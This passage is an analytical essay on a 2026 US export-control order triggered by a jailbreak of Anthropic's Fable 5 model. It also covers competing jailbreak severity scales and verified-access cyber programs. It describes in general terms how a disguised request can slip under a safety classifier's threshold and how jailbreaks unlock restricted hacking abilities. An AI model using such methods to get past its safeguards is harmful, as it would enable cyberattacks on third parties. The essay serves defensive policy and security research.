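Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because a French student in Boston normally counts as a foreign person under these rules. It would also have cut off American tourists in Paris, who do not. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, the order took effect immediately, and Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarks that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Even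 so, Anthropic could hardly have verified the nationality of hundreds of millions of users in one evening.

### What an export control treats as dangerous

An export control is meant to keep a technology from particular recipients, whether or not the technology is faulty. The Commerce Department has often used the same kind of private letter to stop American companies from selling advanced chips to China, and those chips are a concern because they work well.

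Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the two powers that Lutnick cited. Both address the danger that a capability will be transferred. One lets the government impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

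The order's basis in export control explains why Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though Mythos has fewer safeguards. A regulator worried about a defective product would be unlikely to let the less protected model return first, but for export control it was enough that the government knew who would receive Mythos. The order also gave no legal protection against an American who used the jailbreak for crime, since giving an American access is not an export. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users.

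It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote access to software was not an export if the user received neither the source code nor the underlying technology. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't adequately cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the counterargument that a foreign developer could extract the technology by training its own model on a great many of Fable's answers. But the rules don't treat giving a foreign national in the United States a program's machine-readable code as a deemed export, even though an expert can work backward from it to the source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on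 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three things the government might be controlling. The model weights fit the law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. The third is any access to the running model, and to justify a ban that broad, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters can't be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. On this analysis, the legal case depends partly on the engineering question of whether the safeguards work.

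### The four categories and the safety margin

Fable's classifiers are supposed to block only some requests about computer security. Anthropic sorts these requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited use** | Ransomware, sabotage of a power grid | Block |
| **High-risk dual use** | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
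| **Low-risk dual use** | Finding flaws that other models or tools can also find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| **Benign use** | Fixing known flaws, debugging, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The first category contains activities that help attackers far more than defenders. The second contains the daily work of many security professionals.

Finding vulnerabilities falls into either of the middle categories, depending on what competing models can do. By December, other developers' models might be able to find a flaw that only Fable could find in June, and a request to find it would then move from high risk to low. This ties the safeguard to uplift, which seems right in principle. It also makes requests hard to classify, because their wording often won't reveal how well hidden the flaw is.

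This uncertainty is why Anthropic also blocks the probably harmless requests in its safety margin. In an invented example, a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1 by how dangerous they look, and the developer blocks everything above 0.6. An attacker might disguise a request that would normally score 0.9 so that it scores 0.4 and gets through. Blocking everything above 0.3 would stop the disguised request, but it would also block honest engineers' requests that score between 0.3 and 0.6.

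Fable's margin is so wide that a jailbreak can also succeed without giving the user anything dangerous. The user then gets an answer that the classifier was set to block, but that Anthropic would have preferred to allow if it had been sure the request was harmless.

### The dispute over Amazon's finding

Anthropic concluded that Amazon's technique had reached only the safety margin and exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable had identified. In one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, and at least eight other models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

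The vulnerability-finding fits that description. The demonstration fits less well, because Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, without an exception for those that other models can write. Under those rules, it seems Fable should have refused in that one case, even if the result was of little use to an attacker. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic had mentioned only the discovery of minor, previously known vulnerabilities.

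Anthropic also had a strong interest in finding the jailbreak harmless. It was privately valued at $965 billion and had recently filed to list its shares, and its most powerful models were off the market. Anyone with Amazon's report could easily repeat Anthropic's comparison with other models, but few outsiders have seen the report.

One of them was Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fortune* that she judged the behaviour vital to defenders and not a real bypass, and thought that trying to block it would only weaken the model for defence. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it when Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter's main argument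 was that Fable was good, but not uniquely so, at finding flaws, and that the order took the best tools away from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind. The signatories know the field well, though people who defend networks for a living also have an interest in keeping a useful tool.

Sacks disagreed with all of this. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote in a post that the jailbreak got past the guardrails separating the public model from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities, and that a bypass enabling someone to operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. That goes far beyond what Anthropic and Moussouris found in the report. Sacks based his account on conversations with people inside and outside government, and it was not an official finding.

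Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure. Officials treated the bypass of a cyber safeguard as a national security matter in itself. This is close to Qi and colleagues' view that a broken safeguard is a security failure regardless of how useful the model's answer was. Anthropic and Stamos judged the jailbreak by its uplift.

The official statements give little technical detail. Lutnick wrote that he feared the models would reach foreign military intelligence, but Anthropic says his letter did not explain the specific concern. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based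 on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of "the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's centre for testing AI models. He also said that no other department had formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require a review.

Amazon has said even less. A spokesperson said that governments often ask Amazon for advice on security risks and that the company doesn't share the details. Amazon has interests on both sides, since it has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic but also sells cloud computing to customers whom a cyberattack could hurt.

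A better argument for the government is that a narrow bypass may be a warning of worse ones. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Amazon's report convinced officials that someone would soon use a jailbreak to reach the model's more dangerous abilities. Anthropic says somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. FAR.AI found none for Fable in July, but its search left out attacks that adapt to a model's behaviour. Officials therefore had some reason to worry about later jailbreaks, even if this one was harmless.

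The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. The *Washington Post* reported that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, because of concern about who was getting access to Mythos. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The company was also in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the order, but the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparably capable models. Two weeks later, though, OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

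### The remedy and its price

To bring Fable back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers one known technique and doesn't show how well Fable would withstand new ones, which were the better reason for concern. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think that about the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the model had to stay offline for so long.

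When the classifier blocks a request to Fable, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could reproduce Amazon's results, so someone who tries the technique on Fable may get the same help from the older model unless that model's own safeguards block the request. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that only abilities unique to Fable need such strong protection. It also suggests that the fix helped settle the dispute more than it hindered attackers.

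The fix caused more false alarms for honest users doing routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase and promised to refine the classifier. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, whose founder sits on Amazon's board, reports that users soon complained about tighter restrictions on coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions. The new classifier was for cybersecurity, so the biology complaints may have had another cause.

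Anthropic also made four public commitments to the government:

- It will give designated agencies early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before release.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
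- It will work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw, contains a similar but shorter list. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms are undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell what would count as a breach.

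These commitments are much broader than the dispute over one narrow jailbreak that led to them. They give the government early access to future models, which an executive order of 2 June had just made voluntary. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow that order's procedure.

### What a recall or a patch would have required

Anthropic's complaint was that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to "recalling a commercial model". The order had the effect of a recall, but a product-safety regulator would have asked different questions, and so would a security team:

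| | Export control | Product recall | Security patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is wrong** | A capability may reach the wrong people | A defect makes the product dangerous | Someone can get past a protection |
| **What to establish first** | The risk of diversion | The defect, and the harm it could do | That the bypass works, and how serious it is |
| **Who loses access** | Foreign nationals, and here everyone | Owners of the defective product, until they get a remedy | Usually nobody |
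| **What ends it** | The government's consent | Repair, replacement or refund | A fix that works |

Other models could do the same things, which matters differently in each case. If the behaviour was a dangerous defect, a recall should have covered GPT-5.5 and the other models that shared it. A security team would have given the report a lower priority, since fixing Fable alone would barely slow an attacker. The result for Kimi K2.7 is the most awkward one for an export control meant to keep a capability from Chinese military intelligence, because Kimi's developer, Moonshot, is a Chinese company.

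A recall would also have been hard to justify. The regulator would have had to show that Fable was defective, even though security experts were saying it had done useful defensive work. This kind of harm also requires a user who intends it, whereas a typical recalled product hurts people who use it normally.

A patch would have suited a narrow jailbreak better than the order did. Anthropic could have reproduced Amazon's finding and retrained the classifier while Fable stayed online. It keeps customer data from Fable for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and the model was three days old when the order came, so the company could have searched the records for earlier uses of the technique. If the finding had looked more serious, Anthropic could have sent all cybersecurity requests to a weaker model until the patch was ready. But the company would have been judging its own product, and it had a commercial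 reason to call every jailbreak minor.

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) wants Congress to give that judgment to an independent agency. A narrow jailbreak might then require only a patch and monitoring, and moderate uplift might lead to narrower access and more detailed logs. If users could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk capability, the agency could temporarily restrict the model. It would reserve emergency orders for acute threats. The agency would have 72 hours to complete a first review of an urgent claim and 30 days to issue a written decision.

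This would have given the government more choices on 12 June, but the agency would still have had to decide which description fitted Amazon's finding. Rasser thinks 72 hours would be enough because the agency would have tested the model before release and would only need to check one claim. It would also need an agreed way to tell a narrow jailbreak from a serious one, which neither the industry nor the government had at the time.

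## Severity scores for jailbreaks

For nearly two decades, security teams have had an agreed scale for the severity of software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). AI developers now want an equivalent for jailbreaks, partly because they don't expect to eliminate them all. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, of the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. If some jailbreaks will always remain open, developers have to decide which to fix first.

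### What CVSS measures

CVSS rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. An analyst records whether an attack works over the internet, how complicated it is, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a victim has to do something, such as open a file. The analyst then rates the damage to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high. A formula combines these answers into a base score, which doesn't change over time.

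Suppose an analyst applies version 3.1 of CVSS to a jailbreak that anyone with an ordinary account can easily use from anywhere. If she decides that nobody has read, altered or disabled anything without permission, the score is 0. If she follows Qi and colleagues and treats the safeguard as part of the system's integrity, the score is 4.3 if she rates the damage low and 6.5 if she rates it high. She would get the same scores whether the model wrote an insulting poem or a working plan for a nerve agent, because the base score doesn't cover what people do with the answer. Version 4.0 added an optional rating for injuries to people, which doesn't affect the base score.

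### A score that counts models

0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, had already built a "CVSS-like" score for jailbreaks. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* gives the formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × *BV* + 0.15 × *BM* + 0.3 × *RT* + 0.3 × *FD*)

*BV* is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak works on, *BM* the share of tested models, *RT* the share of tested subjects, and *FD* the average quality of the successful answers. In an example from 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a jailbreak scores 6.95 when it works on models from three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average answer quality of 80%.

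This formula rewards a finder for showing that several companies share a problem, which suits a bounty that covers many companies. But it doesn't account for what an attacker could do without the jailbreak, so a jailbreak that got every model to perfectly explain something found in any public library would score 10.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic outlined a different approach on 30 June 2026, when it announced Fable 5's return, and soon afterwards published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The levels are informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic bases the level on four axes:

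- **Capability gain** is how far a successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, such as vulnerability scanners and other AI models. The top score, 4, is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences. The score falls if much of the output is wrong and only an expert could pick out the useful parts.
- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
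- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack. The skill that matters here is skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in hacking.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score.

An assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a weakness that will take a long time to fix, a combination with other open jailbreaks that is worse than each alone, and an output that is dangerous by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives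 an example for each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safe behaviour for many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a database attack that any common tutorial explains is CJS-0.

Expected harm is roughly the number of people who can use the jailbreak times what each of them gains. The scores can still be added if each point stands for about the same multiple, because log(*a* × *b*) = log *a* + log *b*. The zero-gain rule is needed because a product is zero if any factor is zero, but a sum keeps the points from the other axes. Without the rule, a famous, effortless jailbreak that unlocked only tutorial material would still look fairly serious.

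The sum can also understate a serious jailbreak. One that scores 4 on capability gain and 0 on every other axis has the same total as one that scores 1 on every axis, although the first gives someone an expert's abilities. Reviewers are supposed to catch such cases by using their discretion to raise a level, so the result depends on their judgment in the cases that matter most.

The discoverability axis also mixes how hard a technique is to find with how widely it is known. A technique scores 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work, but it can also score 0 because a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential, even if it is a simple trick that a stranger could find the next day.

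### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes its purpose as a common way to measure how severe attempts to bypass models' cybersecurity safeguards are. The Forum set 21 December as the deadline for comments and advised against relying on the ratings in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Four components, each scored from 0 to 3, fall into two groups:

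| | Component | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Similar to the model without safeguards |
| **Severity** | Capability scope | One action or target, with no way to adapt it | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without a redesign |
| **Likelihood** | Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
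| **Likelihood** | Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The severity and likelihood scores add up to a rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware calls the proposal "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's, but has not confirmed that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, helped write it.

Some of the changes are improvements. The bottom score for discovery now depends on the attacker's costs, so a simple trick shouldn't get a 0 just because whoever found it kept quiet about it. The Forum also stresses that the developer should deal with a jailbreak that scores zero through its usage policies and ordinary security ratings, rather than treat it as harmless. Anthropic's label, "informational", could more easily suggest that no action is needed.

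The new top score for capability gain is less clear. Anthropic's top score depends on how dangerous the output is, while the Forum's depends on whether the safeguards still restrict the model at all. For a powerful model, the two give nearly the same result. But suppose someone completely removes the safeguards of a mediocre model whose abilities are freely available elsewhere. The model now performs like the unguarded version, which suggests a 3, but it offers nothing new, which suggests a 0. The Forum puts capability gain first because it treats this component as both a floor and a ceiling for the others, and that reasoning favors a 0.

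### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the moving comparison with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, which many Java programs use to keep logs. Researchers disclosed the flaw in December 2021. It got a CVSS score of 10 because an attacker could use it to take over a server remotely without a password.

If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell, which Anthropic assumes no other tool could find then, the capability gain would have been large. The first reason for raising a level would also have applied, because the flaw was a critical, hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero because every scanner detects it. The jailbreak is therefore CJS-0, although the model's behaviour is the same in both cases and the flaw's CVSS base score is still 10.

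That seems right for deciding what to fix, because blocking the answer today would protect almost nobody and would hinder an administrator checking old servers. But a CJS score is incomplete without a date and a list of the tools the assessor compared the model with. The score can also change within days. A jailbreak that reveals an unknown flaw on Monday may offer nothing new by Friday if someone publishes the flaw in between.

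### Amazon's finding on two accounts of the facts

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding gets no further than the first axis. On the government's account it could go close to the top. The scores below are an application of Anthropic's draft, since neither side published any:

| | Anthropic's account | The government's account |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | 0, because weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit demonstration | Up to 4, if the jailbreak opened up Mythos's hacking abilities |
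| **Breadth** | Not scored | High, if it opened up those abilities in general |
| **Ease of weaponization** | Not scored | Probably high |
| **Discoverability** | Not scored | 0 if only Amazon knew and kept it confidential, more if others had found it |
| **Level** | CJS-0 | Probably high or critical |

The second column relies on David Sacks's description of the jailbreak, which is the strongest version of the government's case. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a more cautious account of the reports that reached officials, in which researchers at Amazon "and several other companies" had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. That isn't enough to score the first axis, because a textbook is useful for cyberattacks too. The administration also called its source a "highly credible trusted partner", which is a reason to believe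 that the jailbreak worked but doesn't show what it unlocked.

The score for ease is based on a comment by Katie Moussouris, who is on the other side of the argument. Willison quotes her as saying, after she read the report, that the prompts worked "because they were defensive requests". If so, using them took no special skill. She takes this as evidence that the behaviour was harmless, but if the model's answers had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, the same fact would have made the jailbreak worse.

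Nearly the whole dispute is therefore about capability gain, which people can test. To rebut Anthropic's comparison, the government would have needed to name one thing in Amazon's report that Fable did and the other models couldn't. A shared scale would at least have made it obvious that this fact was missing.

The scale deals less well with the government's better argument, that a harmless bypass may lead to a harmful one. Anthropic's draft lets reviewers raise a jailbreak's level when it becomes worse in combination with others, but it also stops scoring at zero gain, and it doesn't specify which rule takes precedence. If the Forum's ceiling is strict, a jailbreak with no gain of its own can't get a higher rating.

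### Where safety and security meet in the scales

Capability gain, a measure from AI safety, is how much worse off the outside world is because the model answered. Clymer and colleagues' uplift model measures the same thing. Security teams rarely ask this about a flaw. A bank's broken login page is just as serious if thieves could rob a different bank, because it exposes the money of that bank's own customers. But a criminal who wants help with malware can use any model that provides it, so the capability gain from a jailbreak depends on what help is available elsewhere.

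Ease and discoverability come from security. CVSS rates how complex an attack is, and a companion system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Security teams would recognise the question of how soon someone will use a known weakness in a real attack, regardless of how much damage it would do.

Qi and colleagues hold that a broken safeguard is a security failure whatever the answer was worth. Anthropic and the Forum partly disagree. They put capability gain first, so they count a jailbreak that adds little capability as a failure, but not an urgent one. CNAS had proposed a similar comparison four days before Anthropic published its outline, which is a reason to doubt that Anthropic designed the rule for its own case. One could suspect this because the outline came out on the day the government lifted the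 export controls, and the rule gives Amazon's finding a zero. One of CNAS's four axes, "unlocks", runs from abilities that are already available to severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach. The others are universality, diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak) and depth.

Depth is whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Neither industry scale has it as a separate axis. Depth matters for hacking because an attacker may need a model to keep working for hours. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported that UK AISI developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours, but needed days to extend it to longer automated work.

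Capability gain is also hard to measure when there is no simple task to repeat on another model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) describes a study in which nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would change the risk in one attack scenario, discussed where they disagreed, and then estimated again. Some experts were much more confident than others. Two honest assessors could easily differ by a point or more on capability gain, the axis that decides whether scoring continues.

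### The drifting baseline

Scores measure a jailbreak against whatever else is available, so they can stay low while the danger grows. Suppose developers take turns releasing a model that is 20% better at hacking than the best one before it, and each model's abilities become widely available before the next release. Every jailbreak offers a gain of only 20%, which might earn a 1. After ten releases, the hacking ability an attacker gets from a jailbreak has grown about sixfold (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2), even though no single jailbreak looked serious.

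Companies could also use one another's failures as an excuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If a jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol counts as an available tool, a jailbreak that gets the same help from Fable has no capability gain. OpenAI could then make the same argument by pointing to Fable. Both developers would have a reason not to act, even though attackers would lose some capability if both did. If, as FAR.AI argues, security depends on the weakest model an attacker can reach, the problem is worse, because every developer's jailbreaks would be scored against that model.

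The best reply is that severity scores are meant for ranking repairs, and developers have other ways to judge absolute danger. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the frameworks of all Forum members cover advanced cyber threats. The danger thresholds in these frameworks can stay the same as other tools improve. Defenders also get the better tools, and can use them to fix flaws before attackers find them.

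That answers the objection about gradual growth fairly well, provided companies don't also move their thresholds when competitors catch up. It doesn't address the mutual excuse, but assessors could fix that simply by leaving out tools that an attacker can use only by jailbreaking them. They could also publish a second score against a fixed baseline, such as the tools of January 2026, to show how much of a low rating was due to everyone else's models getting better.

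### Who scores, and what follows from the score

A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own models has an incentive to score them low. The floor rule gives less protection than it seems to, because it applies only after the developer has calculated the score, and a developer that wants a low rating need only find that the capability gain is zero. Anthropic's weapons-related bounty already relies on the company's private judgment. *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* says that Anthropic decides rewards at its "sole criteria and discretion", using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the answers are.

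Many software vendors score their own flaws too, but they normally publish the metric values behind each CVSS score, so outsiders can recalculate it. Jailbreak scores would be harder to check because the evidence may be dangerous to publish. But a trusted outsider who has the jailbreak report can rerun the tasks on other models, so capability gain may be the easiest part of a developer's score to audit.

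CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry, assess its severity and match the government's response to the result. This would remove the commercial interest, although a government in a dispute with a company has interests of its own. Resilient Cyber would give the scale to an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that develops security standards and has a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System, at version 0.8. The article's author is a founding member of that project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. It would therefore not be fully independent of the developers, though NIST and many others also take part.

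The history of CVSS is a warning against relying too heavily on severity scores. For years, US federal agencies set repair deadlines largely by CVSS score. Resilient Cyber cites research that found this no better at reducing risk than fixing flaws at random, because the score doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since replaced the scores with a decision procedure that considers such facts.

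The jailbreak scales have the same gap. None of the four axes records whether criminals are already using a jailbreak, although Anthropic says it would respond immediately to one that was helping to cripple power grids or banks. The axes also leave out what the jailbroken model is connected to. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer-service chatbot with a model that can act by itself on a company's live systems, where the same technique could do far more damage. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) makes a related criticism of tests that measure only a model's capabilities, and describes several capabilities that worried researchers but never became practical threats. Developers can therefore use a severity score to decide which report to open first, but it would be a poor trigger for an automatic recall.

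### Why biology is missing

Both industry scales cover only hacking. They leave out the weapons that developers' strongest safeguards were first built to stop, and this gap would be hard to fix by relabeling the scales.

For hacking, an assessor can compare a jailbroken model with other tools in an afternoon, since a program that exploits a flaw either works or doesn't. Biology has no such quick test. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial took eight weeks, too long to repeat for each new jailbreak, and was still inconclusive about how much the models helped.

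Anthropic's axis is also poorly suited to biology because it gives its highest score to output that helps experts. That makes sense for hacking, where the most skilled attackers can do the most damage, but Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards mainly concern novices. A jailbreak that turned a thousand novices into mediocre virologists might be catastrophic even if it did little for experts.

Some existing scores cover more subjects. 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion Giving Back to the AI Safety Community* describes seven attributes added for kinds of harm that 0DIN's score had been missing, and FAR.AI's leaderboard uses the same test for biology and hacking. They do this by measuring how good or detailed the answers are, without considering what an attacker could have learned elsewhere. A biological severity scale would probably have to begin in the same way, by comparing the jailbroken model with the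 unguarded one, and use experts' estimates for the uplift.

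## Cyber tools for verified users only

Severity scores help a developer respond after a filter has failed. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began to check who was asking for help with hacking, so that they could rely less on the filter.

A filter based only on a request's text must treat a penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own network, the same as a criminal who sends the same request. Suppose 1,000 people ask for code that exploits a particular flaw, and ten of them are criminals. Blocking the request denies 990 honest people an answer, and allowing it helps all ten criminals. If the developer checks identities first, and the check admits 90% of the honest people and 5% of the criminals, then 891 honest people and, on average, 0.5 criminals get an answer. The check turns away the other 99 honest people. These rates are invented, but a better text filter couldn't achieve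 the same result, because the requests are identical.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described the general problem in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, with a link to a malicious web page that the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, they argue that most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask concern synthetic biology in general, so a model that could never help him couldn't help with any bioengineering. They allow exceptions for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children.

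Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that most defences against misuse have to be outside the model, for instance in the scanners that check incoming email. They also thought a developer could detect misuse afterwards more easily than prevent it, since an analyst can study an account's whole history and may be able to match it to a real attack.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Developers have since moved toward this mixed position, keeping their models' refusals but making them stricter for the public and looser for people they have vetted. According to a summary by the website Botcrawl, OpenAI reasons that risk depends on who uses a system, how they use it and what access they have, as well as on what the model can do.

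Identity supplies only part of the missing context, though. A verified tester can still attack a network whose owner never agreed to a test.

### Anthropic's Glasswing and its successor

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company instead gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

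Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June and that the company was adding about 150 organisations to the project. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

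A week later, Anthropic applied the same idea to a public product by releasing Fable 5 alongside the less restricted Mythos 5. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are again the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, slightly below Mythos's 75.3%. The company attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

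Vetting Mythos users restricts access only to abilities that Fable's classifiers block for everyone else. A criminal with a universal jailbreak for Fable could use those abilities without applying for Mythos. This risk was much of what worried US officials in June.

On 6 October, Anthropic opened a wider scheme with three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms:

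| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may apply** | Organisations, and individuals with a paid plan | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| **What it unlocks** | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and bank transfers |
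| **Approved users** | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals need a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. A company's own red team must also document the company's security programme, name the team and its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. It also has to show professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for the top tier, but Glasswing members move into that tier without a new review for current models.

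No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage or election interference. By default, Anthropic keeps the prompts and answers of Mythos users for 30 days, and its staff review conversations that automated monitoring flags. The company may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

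In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify their identity before they could use its newest models through its API. An analyst quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) noted that this verified organisations but not their individual users.

Trusted Access for Cyber followed in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and OpenAI later added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The scheme is now part of Daybreak, the set of security products OpenAI launched in May. In August OpenAI divided access into Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, and Daybreak Red, for work such as testing exploits.

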